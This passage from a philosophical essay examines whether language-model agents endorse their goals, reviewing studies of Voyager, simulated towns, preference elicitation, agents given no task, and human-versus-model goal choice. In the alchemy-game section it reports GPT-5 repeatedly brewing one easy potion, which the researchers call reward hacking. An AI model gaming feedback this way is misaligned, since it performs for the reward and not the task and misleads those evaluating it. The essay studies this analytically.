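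A better test would leave the record of an earlier decision in the agent's memory, remove any instruction to follow that decision, and offer an alternative that is about as good. A planner would tend to stay with the earlier choice but would switch if the alternative became clearly better.

### An agent whose top goal is fixed

Voyager's ultimate goal of exploration is fixed, and GPT-4 chooses only the next step. This arrangement is common because it keeps an agent useful while leaving it some freedom to choose.

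Voyager has no way to reject the ultimate goal, because its response format has a place for reasoning and a place for a task but none for a different goal. If GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that exploring was pointless, the loop would still require a task and send the same directives next time. Frankfurt points out that a person can lose the freedom to act on his desires while his will remains as free as before. GPT-4 has to supply a task whether or not it agrees with the goal, so its compliance doesn't show whether it would have accepted the goal given a choice.

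The prompt also presents the ultimate goal as the game character's, not GPT-4's. A travel agent can book a beach holiday for a client without caring for beaches, and the question of whether she endorses the holiday doesn't arise. GPT-4 could be pursuing the character's goal in the same way.

Voyager does better at revising goals for reasons, but only small goals. When its inventory or surroundings change, GPT-4 has grounds to propose a different goal, and it often does. No consideration can change the ultimate goal. Watson contrasts Hume, for whom reason calculates how to satisfy desires it did not choose, with Plato, for whom reason itself judges what is good. GPT-4's role in Voyager is mostly Humean, but slightly Platonic because it decides what is "novel and interesting."

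Voyager's lists of completed and failed tasks record what happened and contain no intentions for the future. GPT-4 chooses each task afresh. If Voyager collects iron and later makes a shield, the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 suggested a shield because there was iron in the inventory, since the program stores no earlier decision to make one. The only plan that covers a whole run is the one the designers wrote.

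A defender of Voyager might say that the smaller goals can still be its own. An employee whose company sets the objective can own the way she pursues it, and Bratman's law student keeps a broad plan while making the narrower ones herself. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that every autonomous system starts from goals set by a designer or, metaphorically, by nature, and that agents are distinguished by developing new goals while pursuing the old ones. For example, a capuchin monkey learns from its peers to crack things open with a stone to get food, and may then start trying to crack open every object it encounters. Some octopuses learn that they benefit from hunting alongside certain fish, and might then set out to look for those fish.

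This is a good reason not to dismiss an agent just because someone else fixed its top goal. But it does not establish endorsement, because on Frankfurt's account the monkey is a wanton even if its way of cracking nuts is original. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil leave self-governance out of their threshold for agency because they think it requires consciousness and that including it would exclude too much. A language-model agent could therefore meet their threshold, with new goals that come from its own history, and still have no attitude towards those goals.

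Fairly small changes to the setup could make endorsement visible. Wang and colleagues could have added a field in which GPT-4 might keep, amend or replace the ultimate goal, and saved the result for later prompts. They could then have started some runs with a foolish goal, such as counting the same ten blocks of dirt forever. If GPT-4 kept every goal, even a foolish one, it would only be deferring to the prompt. If it replaced the goal at every opportunity, it would be switching between goals like the young man in Sartre's case. It would be more interesting if GPT-4 rejected the goal of counting dirt, kept the goal of exploration, and gave reasons that stayed much the same when the prompt was reworded.

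### The model, the character or the system

Even if a language-model agent did all this, it would be unclear what had endorsed the goal, because there are at least three candidates: the trained model, the character the model plays, and the whole deployed system with its memory.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. In the same way, the chatbot's output stays consistent with many possible characters, and the conversation narrows them down.

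A declared goal could have the same status. If a model writes that it would love to explore the mountains, regenerating the reply might produce a character who would love to start a farm. Such variation would rarely appear at Voyager's low temperature, so the designers' choice of temperature can make a goal look settled even when the model's probabilities are spread over several goals.

Watson remarks that a person split severely enough between standpoints may in effect have none. That seems true of a model that has only been pretrained. Post-training gives it a much more settled character. If the resulting assistant refuses the same requests and gives the same reasons in thousands of separate conversations, the trained model has something like a standing set of values, which people can elicit without a memory file.

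A model that states a goal may only be playing a role. An actor who plays Macbeth every night doesn't want to be king of Scotland, and we can say so because he has wants outside the theatre that differ from Macbeth's. If a model has no wants other than the assistant's, then the assistant's wants are not foreign to anyone. Role play is a strong reason to doubt a single declaration, particularly one that a prompt invited, but a weaker reason to doubt a disposition that appears under almost every prompt.

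The trained model can't supply plans, however, because its parameters record nothing about what a particular agent decided yesterday. The deployed system is the best candidate for Bratman's purposes. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly distinguish a *type* of agent from an individual agent that can access its own history. They think current systems need only be types. They consider Park and colleagues' (2023) simulated town, in which ChatGPT controls each inhabitant, a promising design.

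Every inhabitant of this town starts from a paragraph called a seed memory. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacist who loves his family. The program records what happens to each inhabitant, retrieves the relevant parts before the next action, and uses them to plan each day. The researchers prompted Isabella Rodriguez to hold a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more. Some accepted and changed their plans for the day, while others declined. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that these inhabitants fit their model of an agent inside the simulation, though the seed memory determines much of what each inhabitant will care about. They worry that too detailed a seed could stunt an agent's development as an individual.

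The program also periodically summarises each inhabitant's recent behaviour. After many musical activities, the summary might be "I like music", which then influences later plans. Frankfurt would presumably require more than this, since it describes a first-order liking that a wanton could also notice in himself. An inhabitant who concluded that music was taking up too much of the day, and cut back, would be closer to endorsing or rejecting something.

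On balance, the deployed system is the best candidate for what stands behind the goal, provided that the trained model keeps evaluating what it reads from the memory file. A company's minutes can preserve a decision after everyone who made it has left, but whether anyone still backs it depends on the people there now. Similarly, a saved goal is only a record unless the model can reject it on rereading. Separating the contributions of the model, persona and memory would require interventions such as removing the persona or editing the memory.

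### Asking models what they want

Researchers have tried to measure the preferences of trained models more directly, by asking. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and had them choose one of each pair. They then tried to explain the choices by assigning each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. The utility of an outcome *x* has an average, *μ*<sub>x</sub>, and a variance, *σ*<sub>x</sub>², which allows for inconsistency. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

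P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model would be expected to choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models fitted a scheme like this better, and less often chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

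Random guessing would not have produced this, so the larger models do have orderly preferences of some kind. Watson thinks an agent must rank states of affairs by worth, and the method does recover a ranking. But forced choices can also produce a ranking from someone who doesn't care. Most people made to choose between two brands of table salt a hundred times would probably settle into a pattern. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the preferences models expressed in surveys of cultural values were highly unstable across presentation formats, so some of what such a study measures may come from how the question is asked.

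In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. All five are well behind the current leading models. Their ratings covered the whole scale, with coding tasks tending to score high and repetitive tasks, like counting to a billion, scoring low. When the models were asked again, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average, and for every model except Llama 3.1 they differed by only about 5 points.

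The ratings also predicted choices. In separate sessions, the researchers told each model to pick one of two tasks and carry it out, but stopped the output once the model had chosen. When a model picked the same task both times it saw a pair, that task had scored 12 points higher on average than the other. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work (0.33 to 0.41), but a language model graded the work.

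Any system that had learned how people talk about tedious and exciting work could produce part of this consistency in the ratings, because the tasks varied so widely. They included illegal requests and physical actions that no language model can perform, and task category accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in ratings. The link between ratings and choices is stronger evidence, because it connects what a model reports with what it does when nobody mentions motivation.

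Nahum and colleagues then put short prefixes in front of the tasks, such as a promise of $1,000 for success or a statement that the task was probably too hard and effort would make no real difference. Encouraging prefixes raised the ratings, and discouraging ones lowered them by more. Models were more likely to choose a task when promised money, and they strongly avoided it when told that effort was futile. Discouragement also reliably reduced the quality and length of the work, while encouragement had mixed effects. Under each prefix, the answers were nearly as repeatable as without one, with an average correlation of 0.86.

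So the answers are stable only while the wording stays the same. This doesn't immediately count against endorsement, because people also work harder for $1,000 and give up when they believe effort is useless. These are reasons for a person, and the futility prefix could be a reason for a model too, if it took the claim to be true. The money is harder to defend as a reason, because a model can't spend it. A rating that rises at the mention of a reward looks like a habit learned from human text, and resembles the inherited aversion to divorce more than a judgement about what is worth doing.

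Watson's idea of a cool moment is difficult to apply to language models. He notes that a desire can colour what someone calls good while it lasts, and that she is likely to regret it afterwards. We can find out what she really values by waiting until she has calmed down. Researchers can't do this with a model, because it has no state between prompts to return to, and removing the prefix still leaves a prompt. The closest substitute would be to vary the wording widely and count only the preferences that persist across most of the variations.

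Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do a sample of 60 tasks. The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of a person and at 0.39 with what they expected of an AI. People expected a human to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and an AI not to be, and the models reported high motivation. Since a language model without a body can't walk a dog, this answer is hard to explain unless the models had learned what people find appealing, or what people think they should find appealing, and reported it as their own motivation.

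The researchers claim nothing about inner states or consciousness. Even if we accept that the models behave as if motivated, the experiments measure motivation to do a task, not the model's attitude towards that motivation. The wanton addict would do well in such a study, because he would rate the drug highly twice in a row and choose it over almost anything else. Bratman's kind of commitment is missing too. A model's answers agree across sessions without any of them depending on an earlier one, just as two clerks with the same training may fill in a form identically without either keeping to the other's decision.

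Stable answers still matter, because an agent whose preferences changed with every rewording would have no steady basis for endorsing anything. A researcher could show a model its own ratings, explain that a sentence about money had raised one of them, and ask whether it wanted to keep the higher rating, with its later tasks assigned accordingly. If the model rejected the higher rating in fresh sessions and under different wordings, and then chose its tasks to match, that would be evidence of a preference about its own preferences, which the wanton addict lacks.

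## Observing agents that were given no task

Researchers can study what a model would do with its freedom by giving it tools but no task and recording what it does. We usually learn more about people's interests from how they spend a free Saturday than from a questionnaire, and the same could be true of agents. But even an agent with no task starts from a prompt that people wrote, which may influence what it does.

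### Calculators and palindromes

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built their agent on Qwen3-4B, a language model small enough to run on a laptop. The agent could list, read and write files and run the code it wrote. They prompted it to propose a task whenever the user hadn't given one, solve it, and save a summary in a long-term memory file. Its only record of earlier runs was that file and anything else it had written to disk.

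Over several runs without a user, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a converter from Celsius to Fahrenheit, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to how common such tasks are in the training data, which is very plausible, although they did not test it. Small programs with a clear right answer were a sensible choice anyway, because the agent acted by writing code and a model of this size would probably fail at anything ambitious. But this doesn't explain the palindrome checker, which few people need outside programming exercises.

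*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) gives some indirect support for the training-data explanation. Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 texts from 16 models, which they started on short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," without the formatting that normally marks a chat. The most common subjects differed by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time, while Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature and psychology. Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Their programming texts were mostly basic or intermediate and most often about Python. So this family readily produces exercises even when no scaffold asks for a task. Kwon and Zou hypothesize that Qwen's training included a lot of exam material.

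The agent also sometimes proposed the same task in the next run because it had failed to record that the task was finished, or had saved the result without the task. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. An observer who couldn't see the memory file might conclude that the agent was especially interested in prime numbers, when it had no record of having already written a prime number program.

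The agent also didn't explore its environment unless the system prompt encouraged it to be curious, and then it often got stuck reading the same files. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted in the next run, but it didn't save the request, so the change didn't last long. Nachkov and colleagues describe this behavior qualitatively, without counting how often each task came up, and such a small model is a poor guide to how larger ones behave.

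### Three patterns in eighteen runs

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, observed six leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. It could save notes to a database and message a human operator, but it could not run code. Its final response in each cycle carried over to the next as a private note to itself, along with the full history of the run.

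Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven of them, the agent built something. One agent running o3 began with ant colonies, proposed a "negative pheromone" that would steer ants away from bad routes, and turned the idea into an algorithm. It then wrote a program to test the algorithm and, since it couldn't run the program, traced the code and found four bugs.

In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it started by rereading its notes about itself, and it then revised the experiment. In the other seven runs, the agent reflected philosophically on its own nature. One Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced, and moved on to what kind of consciousness it might have.

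The table shows how many runs of each model followed each pattern. The last column gives the average number of messages the agent sent to the operator per run.

| Model | Building projects | Experimenting on itself | Philosophical reflection | Messages to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
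| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

The pattern clearly depended on the model. If we shuffled the 18 labels at random, three or more of the models would show a single pattern in all their runs less than 2 per cent of the time. The consistency within a model is less impressive, because Szeider used low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2. We may learn little more from three runs of GPT-5 at a temperature of 0 than from one. But Grok 4 also ran at 0 and showed all three patterns, so a low temperature doesn't guarantee the same pattern every time.

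The operator may also have influenced the agents' behavior. The models that turned inward sent the most messages, and the operator's replies were substantive. The operator told the Gemini agent that the point was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom". The agent then chose emergence as its first topic, and the operator approved its definition and supplied examples. Reflective models may seek out conversation, or a model may become reflective by talking with someone who is running an experiment on free agents. Szeider's runs can't distinguish between these explanations.

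### How much "no task" still asks for

Szeider's system prompt includes the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". It also describes the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that "must proactively choose what to explore" and that exists in cycles. The prompt therefore instructs the model to explore, and the remark about cycles gives it an odd fact about itself that many writers would find hard not to write about.

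Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, used much barer prompts, and most of their agents did very little. They gave ten models a folder of records from an invented public service, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing, and up to 50 turns. One prompt was just "Do what you want", another was "You have no assigned task", and a third told the model to explore and decide what to do. Across 1,800 runs with these prompts, the models read the records in 97 per cent of runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 19 per cent. In 80 per cent of runs, they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. When a different prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86 per cent of runs produced something.

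Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. It kept up a line of inquiry in all three of Szeider's runs, but with Kozachek and Srivastava's barer prompts it produced a file or a task in about a third of runs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Kozachek and Srivastava would count a run full of philosophical reflection as producing nothing. Still, the contrast suggests that a good part of the model's self-directed activity in Szeider's study came from the prompt and the scaffold.

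Idleness isn't a neutral baseline either. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction. The scaffold gave it no way to ask anyone, so a model that would have asked looks inactive. Kwon and Zou saw something similar when they put their openings into the usual chat format. The models often replied by asking what the user wanted, which Kwon and Zou attribute to post-training. Training may therefore explain why a model waits for instructions, as it may explain why a model starts a project.

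In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, each with a long-term memory and a limited budget for calling its model. The default prompt described the agents as personal assistants with no independent goals, and at first they mostly reacted to messages. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". The number of spontaneous messages then rose steeply.

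The researchers made other changes during the run and admit that they can't cleanly separate the agents' own development from the effects of the new description. The old prompt discouraged independent goals and the new one invited them, and the agents behaved much as each prompt suggested. The label "spontaneous" also overstates how independently the agents acted. A message counted as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, but background processes kept feeding the agents suggestions about what to do next.

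Even so, the agents did a lot that nobody assigned. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another, called sami, published a book of its essays, which a stranger bought for $5. Sami also made a small game, largely because someone on a forum had asked for one. A record that listed only the agent's products would not show that the idea for the game came from a person.

### Stable disposition or copied habit

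Observation is a good way to see which goals recur and how varied they are. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 20 sessions each with a terminal, web access and an empty file system. The prompt began "You have some free time", and each session could last up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw Mandelbrot sets (a type of fractal) and run Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models often got confused by the tools and quit early.

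The same models were much more alike when they could only write. A language model labelled 336 of their 400 essays on freely chosen subjects as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. So a model can look distinctive or conventional depending on what it has to work with, and a list of its favourite activities describes how it behaves in a particular setting.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also found that models' free writing predicted which questions they chose to answer. They worked backwards from the writing to questions that might have prompted it, and offered these alongside real questions from Quora. The models almost always preferred the questions derived from their writing. This is better evidence of a stable disposition than repetition alone, because the same interest appears in a different test. But both results could come from a single writing habit,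 since a model inclined to write contemplative prose may pick the question that lets it do so.

It is harder to say where the disposition came from. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent because developers had no obvious reason to train a model to prefer musing over troubleshooting. They compare them to the private preferences of individual people. But this argument only concerns what developers rewarded in post-training. People had already written many reflective essays and Mandelbrot programs, and the models could have acquired a taste for both in pretraining without anyone intending it. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test this because they had no access to the models before post-training. They also did not run the sessions with people.

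A goal can reflect both a *stable disposition* and a *copied habit*, as the doctors' daughter's interest in medicine could. If a goal recurs, something keeps producing it, which might be the training text, post-training, the prompt, or a gap in the memory file, as with Qwen3-4B's repeated tasks. The free-time sessions also had no memory of one another, so recurrence across them doesn't show commitment to a goal.

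Differences in what agents do don't show where their goals come from either. In *Is this machine playing?*, agents in 13 runs with identical starting conditions took up different activities. In OpenLife, sami and the agent that composed music both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the model is the same, the difference must come from something else, which could be the agent's history, the people it met, or an early chance choice that its memory preserved.

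In Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment, only the agent could change the folder, so differences between runs came from the model, the prompt or chance. Results varied more between models than between prompts. The share of productive runs ranged from 0 per cent for Gemma-3-12B to 90 per cent for Apertus-8B, although much of what Apertus wrote was filler. Rewording the prompts for two of the models changed the rates substantially, from 30 to 100 per cent for one of them, but each model kept producing the same kind of output. The model is therefore a likely source of the pattern, though the experiment doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Kozachek and Srivastava make no claim about intent or preference, which seems right.

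Comparing a model before and after post-training would help show where its apparent preferences come from. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) did this for short texts, sampling 50 completions from each version on each of eight vague prompts, such as one that asked the model to think of a food. On every prompt, the post-trained version concentrated much more heavily on a few topics. A model's apparent preference for a subject may therefore come partly from post-training, even if no developer chose the subject. Repeating this with agents would be harder, because a model straight from pretraining would probably struggle to use a terminal for ten turns.

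The o3 agent that worked on ant colonies comes closest to endorsement in these studies. It kept to its idea from about the third cycle to the tenth, and the bugs it found gave it reasons to revise the work. This resembles planning as Bratman describes it. But the scaffold put the whole history back into every prompt, so the easiest continuation was always more text about pheromones. Nobody offered the agent a better project or a good argument against this one.

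## Comparing the goals that people and models choose

OMNI uses language models to judge tasks on the assumption that the models have absorbed human interests. If a model's goals are human preferences carried over from text, a model and a person given the same free choice should choose in much the same way, which researchers can test.

### Six potions

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used an alchemy game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. The player can brew six potions, each made from two or four ingredients in a particular order that the player must discover by trial and error. The flask fills if the order is right and stays empty otherwise. With four basic ingredients, a blind guess succeeds one time in 12 for a two-ingredient potion and one time in 24 for a four-ingredient one. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so learning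 one can help with another.

After a short practice round, the player has 144 free trials. On each one, she picks the potion she wants to make and then tries a recipe. Nothing requires her to learn more than one recipe. At the end, a surprise test covers all six potions, and she earns nothing extra for doing well. So a player who learns all six recipes probably does so because she wants to.

The human results come from 175 people who had played the game for an earlier study, *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*. For the models, Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text and included the record of earlier trials in each prompt. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur 50 times each. Centaur's developers trained it further on psychology experiments so that it would imitate human participants.

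Their main measure of variety is goal entropy. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of free trials on which a player chose potion *i*, then:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

A player who always chooses the same potion scores 0, and one who splits her choices equally between two scores ln 2, about 0.69. A player who chooses all six equally often gets the maximum score of ln 6, about 1.79. People averaged 1.67, so most of them spread their choices widely.

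Molinaro and colleagues also measured how often players chose an easy potion, meaning one with two ingredients, and how often they repeated their previous choice. Four of the six potions are easy in the version of the game they print, so a player choosing at random would pick an easy one 67 per cent of the time and repeat the previous choice 17 per cent of the time. People chose easy potions 61 per cent of the time and repeated their previous choice 54 per cent of the time, so they tended to stay with a potion for a while but did not favour easy ones.

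The table gives the averages. In the row on list position, 0 is the first place on the list and 5 is the last.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Share of easy goals | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Share of repeated goals | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
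| List position of favourite goal | 2.11 | 1.66 | 2.42 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 1.16 |
| Success in the free trials | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Success in the surprise test | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and brewed that potion for the rest of the trials. In its median run, it succeeded on every free trial but then answered only one in six test questions correctly, the score of a player who knows one recipe. Qwen3 32B behaved similarly, with slightly more variety. Molinaro and colleagues call this "reward hacking" because the model exploits a known way of getting positive feedback.

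In all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often, and it kept choosing that potion even though it rarely managed to brew it. Its overall share of easy goals is almost identical to people's, but only by accident. Nearly all its choices were easy in most runs and nearly all were hard in the rest, most likely because the game's designers shuffled which potion came first. A model can therefore match the human average without making choices that resemble any person's.

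Molinaro and colleagues conclude that most of the models preferred the first option, but only Claude clearly did. Centaur leaned towards the top of the list. Gemini leaned slightly that way, though its median didn't differ significantly from people's. GPT-5 had no position preference, and Qwen favoured later options.

Gemini was the partial exception. It picked easy potions and repeated itself about as often as people did. Like them, it sometimes went round all six potions in a regular cycle, as if rehearsing. But its performance varied less between runs than people's did between individuals, and it rarely tested recipes in the order the ingredients appeared, which people did about 13 times each on average. Molinaro and colleagues combined all the measures and found the person most similar to each run. For every model, including Gemini, runs were further from their closest human than people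 were from each other.

These results held up fairly well when the researchers changed the set-up. They asked three of the models to reason step by step before each choice. GPT-5 then succeeded on 99 per cent of free trials and became even less varied, with an entropy of 0.04. Qwen's entropy rose to 0.73, still less than half the human figure. Gemini's rose to 1.70, about the same as people's, but it repeated itself much less than they did and cycled through the potions more than twice as often. A prompt that told the models to respond as students taking part for course credit also had little effect on GPT-5, and Gemini's cycles rose to about ten per run, against two for people.

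The people had played on a screen while the models read text, which could explain some of the gap. To test this, the researchers connected a later model, GPT-5.4, to a copy of the original website. It repeated its previous goal 84 per cent of the time, whether or not it had succeeded, and its average entropy was 0.30.

### Ways to pass the time in a living room

A fixed menu can't show which goals people or models would come up with themselves. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 176 people a list of things in a living room, such as pens and chairs, and told them to imagine using these to pass the time there. Some lists had 32 items, and others left out seven of the more entertaining ones, such as dice and a basketball. Some lists included another person, and the rest had a mannequin. Each participant invented at least three activities, each with a goal and a way of keeping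 score, which gave 575 usable activities.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did the same exercise in two versions. In one it received only the instructions, and in the other it also received a particular participant's questionnaire results, which described that person's values and style of thinking.

People's ideas were fairly evenly mixed between physical, artistic and household activities. GPT-4o strongly preferred mental and artistic ones, which made up 74 per cent of its ideas when it had a participant's profile. Relaxation and household activities made up 32 per cent of people's ideas and 3 to 5 per cent of GPT-4o's. Making music with a kalimba, a small thumb piano, accounted for about 1 per cent of people's ideas and more than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's. When there was another person in the room, 58 per cent of people's activities involved more than one player, such as a pillow fight, compared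 with 29 per cent of GPT-4o's without a profile and 24 per cent with one.

Seventy-five other people rated the activities without knowing who or what had written them. They found GPT-4o's activities more mentally demanding, less physical, more novel and more fun than people's. The comparison may slightly favor GPT-4o, because Lu and colleagues used everything that people had written but only the first idea from each of GPT-4o's 176 runs with a profile, and someone's first idea is often better than their third.

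Participants who valued novelty over tradition and security invented activities that raters found more fun and more novel, although the effect was modest. GPT-4o didn't reproduce this pattern when given the same people's profiles. Lu and colleagues conclude that describing values in a prompt doesn't replace a system of values that regulates which goals an agent picks.

That is probably right, but the experiment tested whether GPT-4o can act on somebody else's values, and a model that does this badly may still have values of its own. To find out whether GPT-4o's activities express any such values, researchers would have to measure its values first, as they did with the people, and then see whether those predicted its activities across many runs.

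### Interesting mathematics problems

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, compared judgements instead of choices, which is closer to what the model of interestingness does in OMNI. They asked 63 online participants to think about competition problems for at least a minute each, then rate from 0 to 100 how interesting and how difficult each one was. Twelve models rated the same 18 problems, up to 20 times each.

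The models' mean ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's mean ratings from problem to problem. Ratings from one half of the human group accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the other half's ratings, so the best models predicted the average person's ratings about as well as other people did. However, one of the 18 problems was "What is 28 + 13?", and agreement that this is dull probably raised all of these figures.

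The models did much worse at reproducing the disagreement between people. Suppose half of a group rates a problem 90 and the other half 10. A model that answers 50 every time matches the group's average but nobody's actual rating. Mishra and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. In this example it is 40. The ratings from two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The closest model, Mistral 7B Instruct, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and the others were between 15.6 and 21.9 points away.

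The models' ratings of interest were also closely related to their ratings of difficulty. Difficulty ratings accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in interest ratings for a typical person, and for more than 80 per cent for most of the models. Some of the gap may be noise, since a person rated each problem once, while a model rated it many times, which could average out random differences. But a model that rates problems mostly by difficulty could score well on average without sharing people's reasons for finding them interesting.

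Mishra and colleagues also asked about reasons. Forty-eight contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, said how much various factors matter to them, such as whether a problem's statement is simple and elegant. Their answers varied widely, ranging from unimportant to very important for every factor. Most models gave only one or two different answers per factor, even when the researchers asked them 50 times.

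Open-ended agents often have a language model judge tasks that a language model wrote, as in OMNI-EPIC. Mishra and colleagues therefore also had three models write problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and asked people to rate how interesting the rest were. Each model's problems received an average rating between 59 and 63 out of 100, so people found them reasonably interesting. But models whose ratings agreed with people's on human-written problems did not reliably agree with them on the model-written ones. The best judge's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.34, which was not statistically significant. If this holds more generally, a model's ratings may be a worse guide to what people find interesting once the agent generates its own problems.

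### When similarity is a sign of copying

When people and a model choose similar goals, the similarity is better evidence that the model inherited a preference from people if being good at the task doesn't explain it. In the same way, a wrong answer shared by two students in an exam is more suspicious than a shared right answer, which both may have reached by studying.

The aim of learning all six recipes explains most of Gemini's resemblance to people in the alchemy game. Any player with that aim will stay with a potion until she has solved it, move on to another, and rehearse if there is time left. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning made Gemini cycle more because it solved the recipes sooner. The aim itself still needs explaining, since the prompt doesn't ask for it and GPT-5 seems not to have had it. Gemini could have acquired it from human writing about learning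 and games, or from its developer's training.

A fishing game comes closer to showing people and models making the same mistake. Molinaro and colleagues adapted it from an earlier study of how people stick to goals. On each turn, the player is offered crab, octopus and fish and chooses one to put in a net. The net holds only one kind of animal, so switching means losing the catch so far. People stay with their first choice long after another animal has become the better option. The researchers measured how large the advantage of switching must be before a player is as likely to switch as to stay. For a perfect player this is 0. It was 3.17 for people, 2.67 for Qwen and 2.49 for Gemini, and neither model differed significantly from people.

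This is some evidence that the two models picked up a human weakness, but there are reasons to doubt it. The data from the original experiment were public, and Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini was trained on them. Qwen filled fewer nets than people and was worse at picking a replacement, so it may have been about as stubborn as people only because it was worse at the task in general. GPT-5 was more stubborn than people, at 4.55, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first animal in only 10 of 40 runs. If these models tend to repeat what they did before, some will be about as stubborn as people by chance.

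Other similarities between how people and models choose goals would support the view that the goals belong to the model. The earlier alchemy study proposed that people choose goals by latent learning progress, which is progress that a learner can estimate before her performance improves. Suppose a player has ruled out ten of the 12 possible recipes for a potion. She has never succeeded, so her ordinary learning progress is zero, but she has only two recipes left to try and so has a good reason to continue. *Latent learning progress (LLP) guides hierarchical goal selection in humans*, the slides for the study by Collins, Oudeyer and colleagues, describes performance and learning progress as important signals for choosing goals. A model that chose by latent learning progress would resemble people, but each choice would depend on what that particular model had worked out so far. This would give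 it a better claim to the goal than a general liking for potions would, even if it got this way of choosing from people. Molinaro and colleagues' measures describe which goals the models picked and don't test whether latent learning progress guided the choices.

### When a difference makes a goal the agent's own

The differences that Molinaro and colleagues found are large enough to weaken the claim that models simply carry over human preferences. If GPT-5 had a faithful copy of how people choose goals and acted on it, it would not have brewed the same potion for 144 trials. But a goal that isn't copied from people isn't necessarily the model's own, as the case of Claude shows.

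Claude's choice of potion changed whenever the order of the list changed, so it was choosing by position and had no favourite potion. We wouldn't credit a voter who always ticks the first name on the ballot with political opinions, however unusual her votes were. In the terms philosophers use for endorsement, nothing about the potion gave Claude a reason to choose it, or to stop trying when it failed to brew it.

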